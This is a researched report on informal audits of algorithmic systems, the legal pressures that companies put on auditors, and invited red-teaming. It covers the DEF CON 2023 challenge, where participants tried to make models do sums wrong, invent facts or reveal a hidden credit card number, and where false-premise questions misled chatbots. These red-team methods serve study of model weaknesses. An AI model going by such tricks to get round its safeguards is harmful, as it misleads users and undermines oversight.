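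Even a correct observation can lead people to the wrong cause. In January 2019 the news site VentureBeat posted a picture of two women and two men on Twitter, and the preview cut off both women's heads but neither man's. Some users suspected that the software had learned to focus on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues tested this with 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, choosing ones where the crop seemed more likely to miss the head. The crop missed the head in at most 3 of the 100 photographs for either sex, usually because the software had picked out a number on a sports shirt or a badge.

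This makes the users' explanation less likely but does not rule it out. A sample of 100 can easily miss a rare fault, and the photographs each showed one person, while VentureBeat's picture showed four. The preview was still real, and Yee and colleagues accept that a picture cropped to a woman's chest can be demeaning whatever the software was responding to, since viewers see only the result.

The cause matters more when somebody has to repair the system. If the software was responding to shirt numbers, training it to ignore women's bodies would not have fixed the problem. Users can rarely determine the cause from outside, though company staff can help. During the 2020 tests, a Twitter engineer told users that the tool did not use face recognition, which ruled out one possible explanation.

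### When one case is enough

These weaknesses matter much less if the claim is only that a system can do something, as with the labels in Google Photos. Such a claim needs only one genuine output from an identified system, with the input that produced it. Selection bias cannot make that evidence false. A later version of the system may behave differently, but that does not change what the earlier version did.

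Bandy regards a small scale as a strength in some audits. In a 2013 paper, the researcher Safiya Noble reported that five of the top ten results of a Google search for "black girls" were sexualised or pornographic. According to Shen and colleagues, Noble had been looking for activities to do with her stepdaughter and nieces. One page of results was enough to show what Google could return for a family's innocent search. Searching for a hundred other phrases would have shown how widespread the problem was, but it would not have made those results more acceptable.

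A single case may still not persuade a team to repair the underlying fault. The manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that having a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to persuade coworkers to fix it. In the survey, 62 percent of those asked said that tools for finding more instances of a fault would be at least "very" useful. Several teams also preferred small local fixes, such as blocking particular outputs, to repairing the root cause, because a larger change could have unexpected side effects. A local fix can be enough if the fault is isolated, but interviewees said that blocking outputs sometimes harmed other users.

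According to Shen and colleagues, Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed the stereotyped genders in its translations, but users found the same problem in other languages in 2021. The company could have looked for the problem by testing the same list of jobs in every language it offered that does not mark gender.

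## How has legal risk shaped the work?

Many informal audits would be more convincing if their makers had repeated the test, varied the inputs and published every result. This takes continued access to the system, which its owner can usually withdraw. Artists, programmers and researchers have therefore had to plan for what a company might do to them, and that risk has led some to give up promising projects.

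Companies have usually stopped informal audits by closing accounts, asking app stores to remove tools, or sending lawyers' letters. Few of these disputes have reached a judge, so people starting new projects still have little case law to rely on.

### From a contract to a lawsuit

Most social media companies' terms of service forbid scraping without permission. According to *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024), a company that sues over a breach in the US generally has to prove that a valid agreement existed, that the other side broke it, and that the company suffered damage.

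Somebody who clicked "I agree" when opening an account has probably made a contract. Courts are more sceptical when a site only posts a notice that using it means accepting its terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California court held that Meta's terms did not cover scraping that Bright Data did while logged out, even though the company had agreed to those terms as a user. Damage can also be hard to prove. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped public posts for its advocacy. In 2024, a court found that the scraping had not harmed X, because the posts were already public. X appealed.

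*Social-HUMINT* (2026) cites three cases to argue that courts have repeatedly found that scraping public pages did not breach a contract. This is too strong, since Brown and colleagues treat one of the three, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, as a decision about computer misuse. Testers are probably safer when they log out, but a recommender system's behaviour is mostly visible to logged-in users, so testers often can't study one while logged out.

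A company can close someone's account without suing, and losing an account can be a serious penalty. Barclay, a British programmer whose case appears below, lost a Facebook account he had held for more than 15 years, which was his main way of keeping in touch with family and friends abroad. Midjourney's bans also left Southen without his record of earlier results.

If the tool is a browser extension, the company can ask the store that distributes it to take it down, and may not have to discuss what the extension does. Mozilla's *Legal/Infringement Notices/Facebook* reproduces a notice in which Facebook asked for the removal of several add-ons on trademark grounds, with columns recording whether each one used the name "Facebook" or the "F" logo. An add-on for Facebook can hardly avoid mentioning Facebook. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, defended a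 client's website against another Facebook trademark complaint and argued that such demands too often succeed because people are afraid to fight back or can't find help (EFF, 2015).

The next step is a cease-and-desist letter, which tells the recipient to stop and threatens legal action, and the last is a lawsuit. Facebook went through most of these steps quickly with BrandTotal, a firm that collected data through browser extensions. In September 2020 it disabled the firm's accounts and asked Google to remove the extensions from the Chrome store, and in October it sued, as the law firm Proskauer (2020) reported. BrandTotal apparently sold what it learned as marketing intelligence, so it had a business to defend.

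A lone developer usually gives in much earlier. The maker of Social Fixer (2013), an extension that let people filter their Facebook feeds, agreed to remove the features Facebook disliked, partly to recover the extension's Facebook page and partly to avoid further action. Another extension with similar filters still had its page, as did an ad blocker with more than 200,000 likes. The developer asked a Facebook employee about both, and the employee had heard of neither. Enforcement seems to have depended partly on which extensions Facebook happened to notice.

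### When does breaking the rules become a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue if they lost at least $5,000.

The Act worried auditors because "authorization" might depend on a site's terms of use, not only on technical barriers such as passwords. If it did, a researcher who opened a fake account in breach of the terms could be committing a federal crime, and a company could change what counted as criminal by editing those terms.

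Sandvig, who had doubted in a 2014 paper that researchers could make much use of sock puppets under this law, later challenged it in court with other academics and a media outlet. In 2018 a federal court in Washington recognised the researchers' free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites". In 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, it held that breaking a site's terms without getting past a technical barrier is not a crime under the Act. It dismissed the case because the law did not cover the planned research. The ruling gave the researchers much of the reassurance they wanted, although one trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

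The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a database he had permission to use. The Court held that misusing such access did not "exceed" it. In 2022 the Justice Department announced a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) explains. The policy restrains only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also might not protect an artist who checks a video feed for racial bias, because that might not count as security research.

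Companies can still use the Act by withdrawing permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures had gathered data through the accounts of consenting Facebook users. The court found that this access became unlawful only when the firm continued after Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. Such a letter can therefore change the legal status of what the recipient does next.

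This is roughly how American law stood at the end of 2024, based mainly on the cases that Brown and colleagues describe:

| What the tester does | Terms of service | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapes public pages while logged out | May not apply | Generally does not apply |
| Scrapes through a valid account | Usually apply | Access is authorised until the company withdraws permission |
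| Carries on after a letter and a block | Usually apply | Can be a violation |
| Opens a fake account | Usually forbid it | Breaking the terms is not enough for a crime, according to one trial court |
| Gives volunteers a browser extension | Volunteers may be in breach | Probably depends on the volunteers' own access |

Short projects therefore carry less legal risk than long ones. Weckert could pull a cart of phones through Berlin and leave before anyone at Google knew about it. An auditor who wants to follow a system for a year has to keep collecting data after the company finds out, and may have to stop just as the data becomes useful. Tactical media artists already preferred quick actions for artistic reasons, but replication and long-term measurement, which would make the findings stronger, are the most exposed to legal threats.

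Xiao and colleagues faced a different obstacle, fraud law, when they planned a study of online age checks. They wanted participants to put on simple disguises and present various identity cards. They made sure that the study would not require unauthorised access to any computer, but it would still involve giving false information.

Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to deprive someone of money or property. The Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as a kind of property, so even a researcher who earns nothing may not be safe. But an appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover television reporters because their only scheme was to expose bad practices, which it did not consider fraudulent. Xiao and colleagues report no fraud convictions of academic auditors. They worry more that officials could use these laws against research they dislike, such as a study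 showing that a state's mandatory age checks don't work. In 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against someone who had revealed that a government website was leaking private data.

### Facebook without the numbers

In 2012 the artist Ben Grosser released *Facebook Demetricator*, a browser extension that removed the counts of friends, likes and comments from Facebook. For example, "16 people like this" became "people like this" (Grosser, 2012). Grosser had noticed how much attention he paid to these counts and wanted other users to find out how they behaved without seeing them. Users could turn the counts back on at any time.

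Demetricator acts on a live system but doesn't record any results, so it doesn't quite pass this report's working test for an informal audit. It would still make a good tool for one. A researcher could hide the numbers from a random half of a group of volunteers and compare how often each half liked or commented on posts. Grosser asked users whether their behaviour had changed, but only people curious about the numbers were likely to install the extension and reply.

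When the extension was new, Grosser saw a lot of traffic from Facebook's offices, but he heard nothing from the company for years. Grosser wrote in a note added to press extracts in *Demetricators and Safebook in Aftenposten (Oslo) and FAZ (Frankfurt)* that in 2016 Facebook "got Demetricator kicked off the Chrome web store". He gives no reason for the removal. The extension has since returned to the Chrome Web Store, where its page, *Facebook Demetricator*, now shows 837 users.

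Facebook could also break the extension without legal action, because Demetricator has to recognise each number in the page's code. Facebook changed that code constantly, so Grosser asked other programmers for help. He dates the work from 2012 to 2022.

About seven years after Demetricator came out, Instagram, which Facebook owns, began testing a version that hid the number of likes on other people's photographs. Instagram said it wanted people to focus on the photographs and not the likes, a reason much like Grosser's. The test suggests that the company did not consider hiding the numbers harmful to users, though it doesn't prove that Grosser influenced it.

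Google has removed extensions that interfered with its business. AdNauseam hides advertisements and clicks on all of them, so advertisers cannot tell what a person is interested in. In January 2017 its makers learned that Google had banned it from the Chrome store after about a year there. Princeton CITP's *AdNauseam, Google, and the Myth of the “Acceptable Ad”* says that Google also prevented people from installing it by hand, and Consumerist's *Why Is Google Blocking This Ad-Blocker On Chrome?* (2017) reported that the extension had stopped working for existing Chrome users.

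Google had a reasonable objection to AdNauseam, since advertisers who pay for clicks don't want to pay for automatic ones. Google Will Eat Itself had been a problem for the same reason. But Google both ran the store and sold the advertising, so it was judging a tool designed to undermine its own income.

Three weeks after Mozilla published its findings about YouTube, Google warned that it might remove Mozilla's RegretsReporter extension for violating store policies, a researcher on the project recalls in Fast Company's *Big Tech has a glaring double standard*. The timing looks suspicious, but the warning could also have come from a routine check, or the publicity could have led somebody to look at the extension for the first time. Mozilla was still able to run its experiment on YouTube's "dislike" button afterwards.

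### Forty-eight hours to reply

Louis Barclay wanted to use Facebook without its news feed. Most posts in the feed come from friends, groups and pages that a user follows, so unfollowing them all leaves it nearly empty without removing any friends. Barclay did this by hand and found that he spent far less time on the site. In July 2020 he released Unfollow Everything, a free Chrome extension that automated the unfollowing, and thousands of people downloaded it.

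Academics at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland then began studying how the feed affected people's happiness and the time they spent on Facebook. They compared people who had removed their feeds with a control group who had kept them. Participants agreed to share how long and how often they used the site, along with counts of what they followed. The only data Barclay collected from users outside the study was the proportion of their friends, groups and pages that they still followed, to check that the extension was working.

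In July 2021 Facebook's lawyers told Barclay to take the extension down and gave him 48 hours to respond. They wrote that automatic unfollowing broke the terms of service, and that Facebook had permanently closed his accounts there and on Instagram. If he used either site again, the company would treat it as unauthorised access to its computers. It also demanded that he never again make a tool that interacted with its products. In a second letter, the company offered to consider restoring his accounts if he signed an agreement not to make such tools and to pay at least $30,000 if he broke it. These details come from *Complaint* (2024), which the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in a later case against the company. The complaint gives only one side's case, but Barclay had published redacted copies of both letters.

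Barclay refused to sign the agreement but withdrew the extension. In an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, he explains that the case would probably have gone to a British court, where he would have had to pay Facebook's costs if he lost. He could not afford that risk, however strong his arguments were. The Neuchâtel researchers could no longer use the extension, so their study ended.

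### A court waits for the code

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, decided to build a successor, Unfollow Everything 2.0, and to get legal protection before releasing it. On 1 May 2024 he asked a federal court in California to declare the tool lawful.

His study would have been stronger than the one it replaced. Each volunteer's feed would be off one week and on the next, so the researchers could compare each person's weeks with and without it. Someone who was already trying to spend less time on Facebook would be doing so in both conditions. The tool would record the time each volunteer spent on the site and count the different accounts they saw, but send the researchers no names or posts. Volunteers would also report whether they felt more in control and whether they enjoyed the site any less.

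The complaint relied mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a law best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. It also protects people who supply tools for restricting access to material that they or their users find objectionable. The *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), filed by the EFF, ACLU of Northern California and Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that Congress wanted to encourage such tools, and that a company could not cancel the protection by rewriting its terms of service.

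The court never decided whether this was right. The judge dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Corley, 2024) on 22 November because the dispute was still hypothetical. Zuckerman had a detailed design but no working code, and Meta (formerly Facebook) had not contacted him about the tool. The letters to Barclay did not count, because Barclay had no connection with Zuckerman and the dispute had to be about Zuckerman's own tool.

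Zuckerman had wanted a ruling before paying to finish the tool, so the decision left him in an awkward position. But the judge was right that he could write the code without releasing it, and nothing in the complaint suggested that writing it was illegal. He could also have shown Meta the design and asked for its view. If Meta had objected, the dispute would have been much more definite, but Meta might also have closed his account.

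Judge Corley dismissed the case without prejudice, so Zuckerman can sue again. In *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, which appeared online in December 2025, Zuckerman and Brickman (2024) say that the court had invited them to return with working code. They add that their laboratory was still trying to reproduce the tool and that Meta had made this difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* page now lists the lawsuit as concluded and dismissed.

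Even a victory might have protected the maker of a filter only from a lawsuit. Zuckerman and Brickman accept that Meta could still obscure its code or refuse to provide the necessary functions. The argument would also fit Demetricator, which hides material, better than it fits an audit that only records what a platform shows. An auditor could add a filter to a research tool to seek the same protection, but a court might not extend it to the data collection.

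### Volunteers and the people around them

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, of New York University, studied political advertising and disinformation on Facebook without opening fake accounts. Their Ad Observatory project instead used a browser extension, Ad Observer, to collect the ads that volunteers saw, along with limited information about why advertisers had targeted them.

Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter in late 2020. Unlike Barclay, they were able to refuse its demand, and they kept the tool running. In August 2021 Facebook suspended their personal accounts, which showed that using real volunteers did not protect a project from the company.

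AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation in Berlin, had much the same trouble with Instagram. Its volunteers installed an extension that recorded which posts appeared in their feeds. AlgorithmWatch compared these with everything that selected accounts had posted to see which kinds of pictures Instagram favoured. In 2020 it reported that pictures showing bare skin were more likely to reach the volunteers. Facebook objected, and in 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended the project, saying that an organisation of its size could not risk a court case against such a large company.

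Without the comparison with everything the accounts had posted, volunteers' reports of seeing a lot of swimwear might only have meant that the accounts posted a lot of it. The comparison provided the baseline needed to answer Bandy's question, "compared to what?", but AlgorithmWatch still could not see Instagram's code, and the volunteers may have differed from other users.

Facebook's objection to the Instagram study was partly about data protection. A volunteer can agree to share a feed, but the feed also contains posts from people who haven't agreed. Ad Observer had less of this problem because it collected ads, which advertisers had paid to spread.

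Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person who collects personal data needs a legal basis, and normally has to tell the people concerned and respect certain rights, such as the right to object. The regulation still covers personal data that somebody has made public. Brown and colleagues note that it can also apply to an American researcher who monitors the behaviour of people in the EU.

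Researchers get some exceptions. They can often rely on a "legitimate interest" if they document why the benefits outweigh the risks to the people in the data. They may not have to notify each person if this would take disproportionate effort, or let people withdraw if this would distort the results. In return, they must collect only the data they need, keep it secure and, where possible, replace names with codes. The regulation also requires member states to reconcile data protection with journalism and with academic, artistic and literary expression, so artists may have more freedom, depending on the country.

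A project such as Lovely Faces would be hard to justify under these rules today because it published far more personal data than was needed to demonstrate scraping.

European testers may also face claims over databases. *PETLP* (2025) explains that a platform that has invested substantially in organising its data can object when someone extracts a large part of it. The paper also describes many datasets that researchers depend on as in legal limbo. EU law now requires the largest platforms to give researchers some access to public data, and in 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok was restricting that access too much.

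### The companies' reasons

The companies have good reasons for distrusting outside tools. Zuckerman and Brickman call Facebook's restrictions understandable after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, although Zuckerman had taken the company to court. A data scientist had used a personality quiz to collect information on 87 million Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which used it to target advertisements. The public blamed Facebook for letting this happen. After such a scandal, a company will not be reassured by a stranger's claim that an extension is for research.

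Audits also raise security concerns, because an extension that can read a person's feed may also be able to read private messages. Zuckerman and Brickman mention warnings that Reports+, a popular tool for analysing one's own Instagram account, collected users' login details. They don't confirm the warnings, but a platform needs to look into such warnings without waiting for a theft.

Some tools reduce other people's income as well as the platform's. Grayjay, an app that combines videos from several sites, shows YouTube videos without advertisements, so the people who made the videos lose their share of the advertising income. YouTube's lawyers sent Grayjay two cease-and-desist letters, and Zuckerman and Brickman have some sympathy with YouTube. They propose working out who gains and who loses from each tool before deciding whether the law should protect it.

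By that method, Unfollow Everything looks fairly harmless. Its users chose to install it, it automated something Facebook already let them do, and it gave Barclay almost no information about them. Facebook could lose advertising income when people spent less time on the site, but it has no obvious right to their time. Ad Observer is harder to judge, because a mistake in its code could have captured private posts. An independent inspection of the code would have removed much of that risk without closing anyone's account.

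Technology companies do a lot of scraping themselves. Brown and colleagues recall that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once used Google's results to improve its own. When Google caught it, a Microsoft vice-president replied that "everyone does this". This weakens any claim that automated collection is wrong in itself, though it does not refute the privacy concerns.

### How people reduced the risk

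Some auditors avoid using the company's system. Crawford and Paglen trained their own model on ImageNet, which was open to researchers at the time, so they did not need an account that anyone could close. Auditors who build a copy of a system also do not have to deceive the system's owner. But the results then apply to the copy, as they did with Bridle's experimental car. The method works best when the company or research group has released part of the real system, such as its training data.

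Others work with their own data. Lapine could search for her own face and publish what she found without exposing another patient. This avoids most consent problems, but one person's data can rarely show how a system treats different groups.

Recruiting volunteers solves that problem and gives the auditor real feeds to study, but it can pass some of the legal risk on to them. Brown and colleagues warn that a company could accuse volunteers of breaking the terms they accepted when they opened their accounts. An auditor should tell them this before they install anything. The other main risk is to privacy, which the design of Unfollow Everything 2.0 reduced by keeping each user's friends list on their own computer.

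People can also limit the deception. Xiao and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used altered identity documents to request personal data from online services. The researchers altered only photocopies, and only details that an applicant could legally have blacked out, such as the signature. Another team, studying how the Oregon State Police monitored social media, expected the police to refuse a request for the source code, so it asked for code logs and analysed those instead.

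Anonymity can protect a tester from retaliation, but it makes the evidence harder to trust. Readers cannot ask an unknown person how many attempts a result took, or judge whether that person had a reason to invent it. Cirio preferred to use his own name for political reasons, which also made his claims easier to question. A compromise would be to give the full records to a journalist or university that could check them without naming the tester.

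Universities give researchers less legal protection than they seem to. Brown and colleagues point out that a university's lawyers represent the institution, so a researcher facing a serious threat may need a separate lawyer. Research ethics boards usually do not assess legal risk, although many academics assume they do. Zuckerman sued Meta as an individual, not on behalf of his university. Still, he had a salary and lawyers from the Knight Institute, while Barclay had to weigh the possible costs alone.

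The risk also varies within a university. Xiao and colleagues compare a tenured professor with a graduate student on a visa, who might lose the right to stay in the country after a fraud conviction. If the people with the most to lose avoid this work, fewer auditors will have first-hand knowledge of, for example, how a system treats immigrants. Nobody can count the projects abandoned before anyone heard of them, so the known cases probably understate the effect.

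Getting the company's permission removes most of the legal risk. But Xiao and colleagues warn that a company may try to steer the research, and that company programmes that invite outsiders to report faults can require secrecy or long delays before publication. A tester who accepts such conditions may be unable to tell the public about a fault.

### Does it help to call it art?

Artistic status helped most clearly when the Swiss prosecutor dropped the case over Bitnik's ecstasy pills. The prosecutor was a public official who had to weigh the value of an exhibition against a minor offence. Companies have been less swayed by artistic status. By the artists' account, Google's lawyers knew that Google Will Eat Itself was art, and even liked it, but still asked the group to stop. Demetricator won an art award for 2012–2013 but was still removed from the Chrome store three years later.

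American law gives artists roughly the same protection as journalists and researchers. It covers much of what they publish, but not everything they do to get it. In the case of the undercover television reporters, the court that rejected the fraud claim also said that "there is no journalists' privilege to trespass". Activists who used a fake identity card to enter a Planned Parenthood conference had to face a racketeering claim. Calling the act a performance would probably not protect an artist who did the same.

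A work's purpose can matter more legally than whether it is called art. A campaigner in Virginia found Social Security numbers in the state's public land records and published those of several prominent residents to show how carelessly the state handled them. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that Virginia could not punish her, because the numbers were an essential part of her message. Her protest resembled tactical media, though she apparently did not present it as art. Anyone could check her claim by looking up the same records.

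But the constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, not private companies. It could stop Virginia from punishing the campaigner, but it would not have required Google to keep Demetricator in its store or Facebook to give Barclay his account back.

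## What happens when artists are invited to test models?

Invited testers avoid most of these legal risks, but the host decides what they may try and what happens to the results. AI companies usually call this kind of testing red-teaming, which means acting as a system's adversary to find its weaknesses, normally with its maker's consent. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, trace the practice to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates and to military war games. They also note that before bug bounties became common in the early 2010s, most companies were more likely to threaten hackers than to reward them.

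In 2023, three artists were invited to show work alongside a public test of language models. In 2024, OpenAI gave about 300 artists early access to its video generator, and they kept it until some of them shared their access with outsiders.

### Eight models under code names

The public test was the Generative Red Team Challenge, held in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In the White House article *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) calls it the first public event of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models' developers were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

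Participants queued for a laptop, then had 50 minutes alone with it, according to Cybernetic Forests. They could switch between the models, which appeared under code names. They chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong, invent a landmark or reveal a made-up credit card number. When they thought they had succeeded, they sent the conversation to a human grader. Each success earned points on a leaderboard, and the top three players won graphics cards worth $4,500 each.

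The companies had volunteered their models, so nobody risked a ban for making them fail. Southen lost three Midjourney accounts for doing much the same thing without an invitation. But the companies could have withdrawn, and Salvaggio suspected that this possibility influenced the design. The code names protected the companies, because participants could not tell whose model had failed.

### What the success rates measure

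The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, which mistakes the accepted submissions for the total, gives the success rates for individual tasks:

| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
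|---|---|---|
| Faulty maths | 1,668 | 76% |
| False geography | 1,069 | 61% |
| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrecting for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Calling one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

People submitted a conversation only if they believed they had succeeded, so these figures show how often graders agreed with them, not how often the models failed. Graders accepted about three-quarters of the claimed maths errors. The low figure for human rights may mean that the models resisted, or that participants and graders disagreed about what counts as an excuse. Across all the tasks, about 15 percent of conversations led to an accepted submission, although some people tried much harder than others.

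One well-known trick for getting around a model's rules failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a false claim worked better. When a contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, a chatbot described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant producer. An ordinary user could make the same mistake in a question without trying to trick the model.

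OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the official report's summary, which supports this point by warning that people who mention their opinions or background may accidentally steer a model towards the answer they want to hear. Staff at Google and Cohere, two of the companies that supplied models, co-wrote the report, which states that its authors worked independently.

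The published conversations do not identify the companies, so outsiders can't retest a particular company's model to see whether it improved, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face analysis. The combined results also don't show how any single system behaves, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra safety layers. Developers have since replaced the 2023 models, and current ones are far better at mathematics.

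### Did the points reward old tricks?

Salvaggio argued in Cybernetic Forests that the contest encouraged players to work fast and practice known attacks, even though thousands of hackers had been invited to find new ones. The laptops came with a list of known methods, and beginners' tasks were worth about 20 points each. Someone who spent the session inventing a method might leave with no points. Players also got a new identity each time they queued, so they could work out the answers in one session and enter them quickly in the next. Salvaggio would have preferred small groups with no time limit, but admitted that such groups might have found nothing.

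The organisers asked for new methods. One task required participants to elicit a harmful response without using any technique from the handout. It attracted 678 conversations, slightly more than the 643 for a task that required a known technique, but only about 4 percent of all conversations.

The winners' scores support Salvaggio more strongly. According to the *Generative Red Team Challenge* slides, the first-place player scored 510 points from 21 accepted submissions, about 24 points each, and the third-place player scored 360 from 18, or 20 each. If beginners' tasks were worth about 20 points, the winners earned their points mostly from easy tasks. The top player made 24 submissions, or one every two minutes if they all came from a single session, which would leave little time to invent anything.

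Participants also favoured tasks with a clear answer. They held 2,350 conversations for the hidden credit card number task, but only 414 for finding harmful behaviour that a model showed in another language but not in English. That task takes longer and needs someone who knows both languages. Knowledge from outside the American technology industry helped. Salvaggio credits the researcher Avijit Ghosh with pointing out that at least one model failed to recognise caste as a form of discrimination.

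The organisers changed the design in 2024. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an open-ended bug bounty in which 495 hackers tested one named model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. They earned cash by showing that the public needed to know more about what the model could do or how it could cause harm. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls this event "less flashy and more procedural". Naming the model made the findings easier to check, though representatives of its developer still decided which ones deserved a reward.

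### Artists at the door

In 2023, the first booth people saw on entering the test room belonged to the Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (ARRG!). Its members there were Salvaggio, Caroline Sinders and Steph Maj Swanson, who had found Loab. The group's page, *ARRG!* (2023), says that it had no relationship with the model companies and no part in decisions about the event, apart from Salvaggio's honorary role on an equipment committee. The artists were therefore guests of the conference, and nobody had asked them to test the models.

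The artists showed films on two screens. In Swanson's *Suicide III*, which played where people waited for the test, a deepfake of President Biden announces a Department of Counter-Augury to protect America's future from the AI companies. At first, the film looked like a real announcement. Sinders questioned software that sorts facial expressions into six emotions. Most of these works comment on AI without testing it. Salvaggio's *Sensual Noise* came closest to an audit, collecting abstract pictures that an image generator's filter had blurred as unsuitable.

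The group calls its approach "cultural red teaming", a phrase that Salvaggio, Sinders and Swanson used as the title of a 2025 article in the journal *Critical AI*. In 2023 Salvaggio described a cultural red team as people who resist group thinking and challenge a room's unspoken assumptions. In a talk at the conference, published as Cybernetic Forests' *The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (ARRG!)*, Salvaggio said that artists could also ask "whether we really needed" these systems. A security tester wants to know if an outsider can make a chatbot reveal a secret, while an artist might ask where the company got its data or who will suffer from the chatbot's mistakes.

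Red-teaming has always involved more than typing prompts. Singh and colleagues include a method called alternative analysis, in which somebody makes the best possible case against the prevailing view. A security specialist told them that red-teaming had meant persuading people to carry out a risk assessment, and that attacking models was not the job. By that standard, the artists were closer to traditional red-teaming than many of the people typing prompts at the laptops.

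However, a traditional red team reports to somebody who is supposed to listen. The group's panel filled its room, but Salvaggio wrote afterwards that the most important people at the event paid the artists little attention. Salvaggio added in 2025 that the top organisers never spoke to the artists and did not invite them back. After the White House became involved, the artists understood that they should not be "explicitly political", although the Biden film still went on show. Salvaggio also credits the organisers with inviting the group when they knew its work would be critical.

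### What the public events achieved

Singh and colleagues studied public red-teaming by interviewing 26 people and observing three events, including the one at DEF CON. One of the two organisations behind the study had helped to host that event, so the study is not fully independent. Singh and colleagues still make the serious criticism that the public could only evaluate systems companies had already built, and had no direct say in systems still in development.

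The study is more positive about education. People learned how to use the models and how the models fail, which matches Salvaggio's experience of meeting many visitors who had never typed a prompt. But educating the public doesn't in itself make a model safer.

Two other events in the study made more use of what participants already knew. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials and experts compared five models' answers to the same questions. They rated the answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harm. The other event, in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined testing with practical uses of AI in Black people's lives.

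None of these events could show what happens when millions of people rely on a model every day. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) says that red-teaming works well for specific weaknesses in a system but can't by itself deal with harms in social settings. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users".

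More recent testing has included people left out of earlier events. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes community testing of image generators in the Global South, carried out because developers have based their safety measures largely on Western expectations. The participants joined as members of their communities, not as artists.

### Three hours of Sora

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, opened it to the public through a page on the website Hugging Face. They shared the access OpenAI had given them, not the model's code. Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, says people made 217 videos before OpenAI shut off access three hours later.

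Jake Elwes, who made the Zizi Project, helped organise the protest and signed its open letter with artists including Memo Akten. They wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but was using them as unpaid researchers and "PR puppets". Hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback for a company worth $150 billion, and a few would get to screen their films through a competition. OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. The signatories were not against AI, and recommended several open-source video generators.

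OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had helped it choose new features and safeguards. In *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, Goldman (2024) quotes a spokesperson saying that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". The company said it had been glad to offer free access and would continue to support artists through grants and events. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) adds that artists had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details.

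Both sides could be right about the facts, because people can volunteer for something and still object to its terms. The artists benefited from unlimited free use of an unreleased tool, and OpenAI benefited from their testing and publicity. It is hard to say whether the exchange was fair. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) that "we know far too little about this work".

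For an audit, the approval rule matters more than the pay. A company that approves every result before publication can bias the evidence in its favour, even if every tester is honest. The spokesperson did not address this rule in the reply Goldman reports.

The protest revealed much more about the testing programme than about Sora. The letter made specific claims about the programme's terms, which other participants could confirm or deny. The 217 videos could have been a useful sample if somebody had kept every prompt and result and reported how often the model failed. But the artists were making a point about access and did not present the videos as a sample.

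### Who gains when a fault is fixed?

Fisher (2020), in *The Play in the System*, asks what disruption is worth if artworks that criticise companies end up helping them "close their loopholes". Her first example is Amazon Noir, the project that assembled whole books from Amazon's previews. According to Fisher, Amazon threatened legal action and then bought the software for an undisclosed sum, on condition that the artists signed a non-disclosure agreement. That agreement makes the settlement hard to check.

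Fisher accepts that the gains from such art seem mostly symbolic and that it is inadequate on its own, but she doesn't conclude that it is useless. She compares the artist to a parasite, which depends on its host but can redirect some of the host's resources. In this case, Amazon funded a work against itself by paying for the software.

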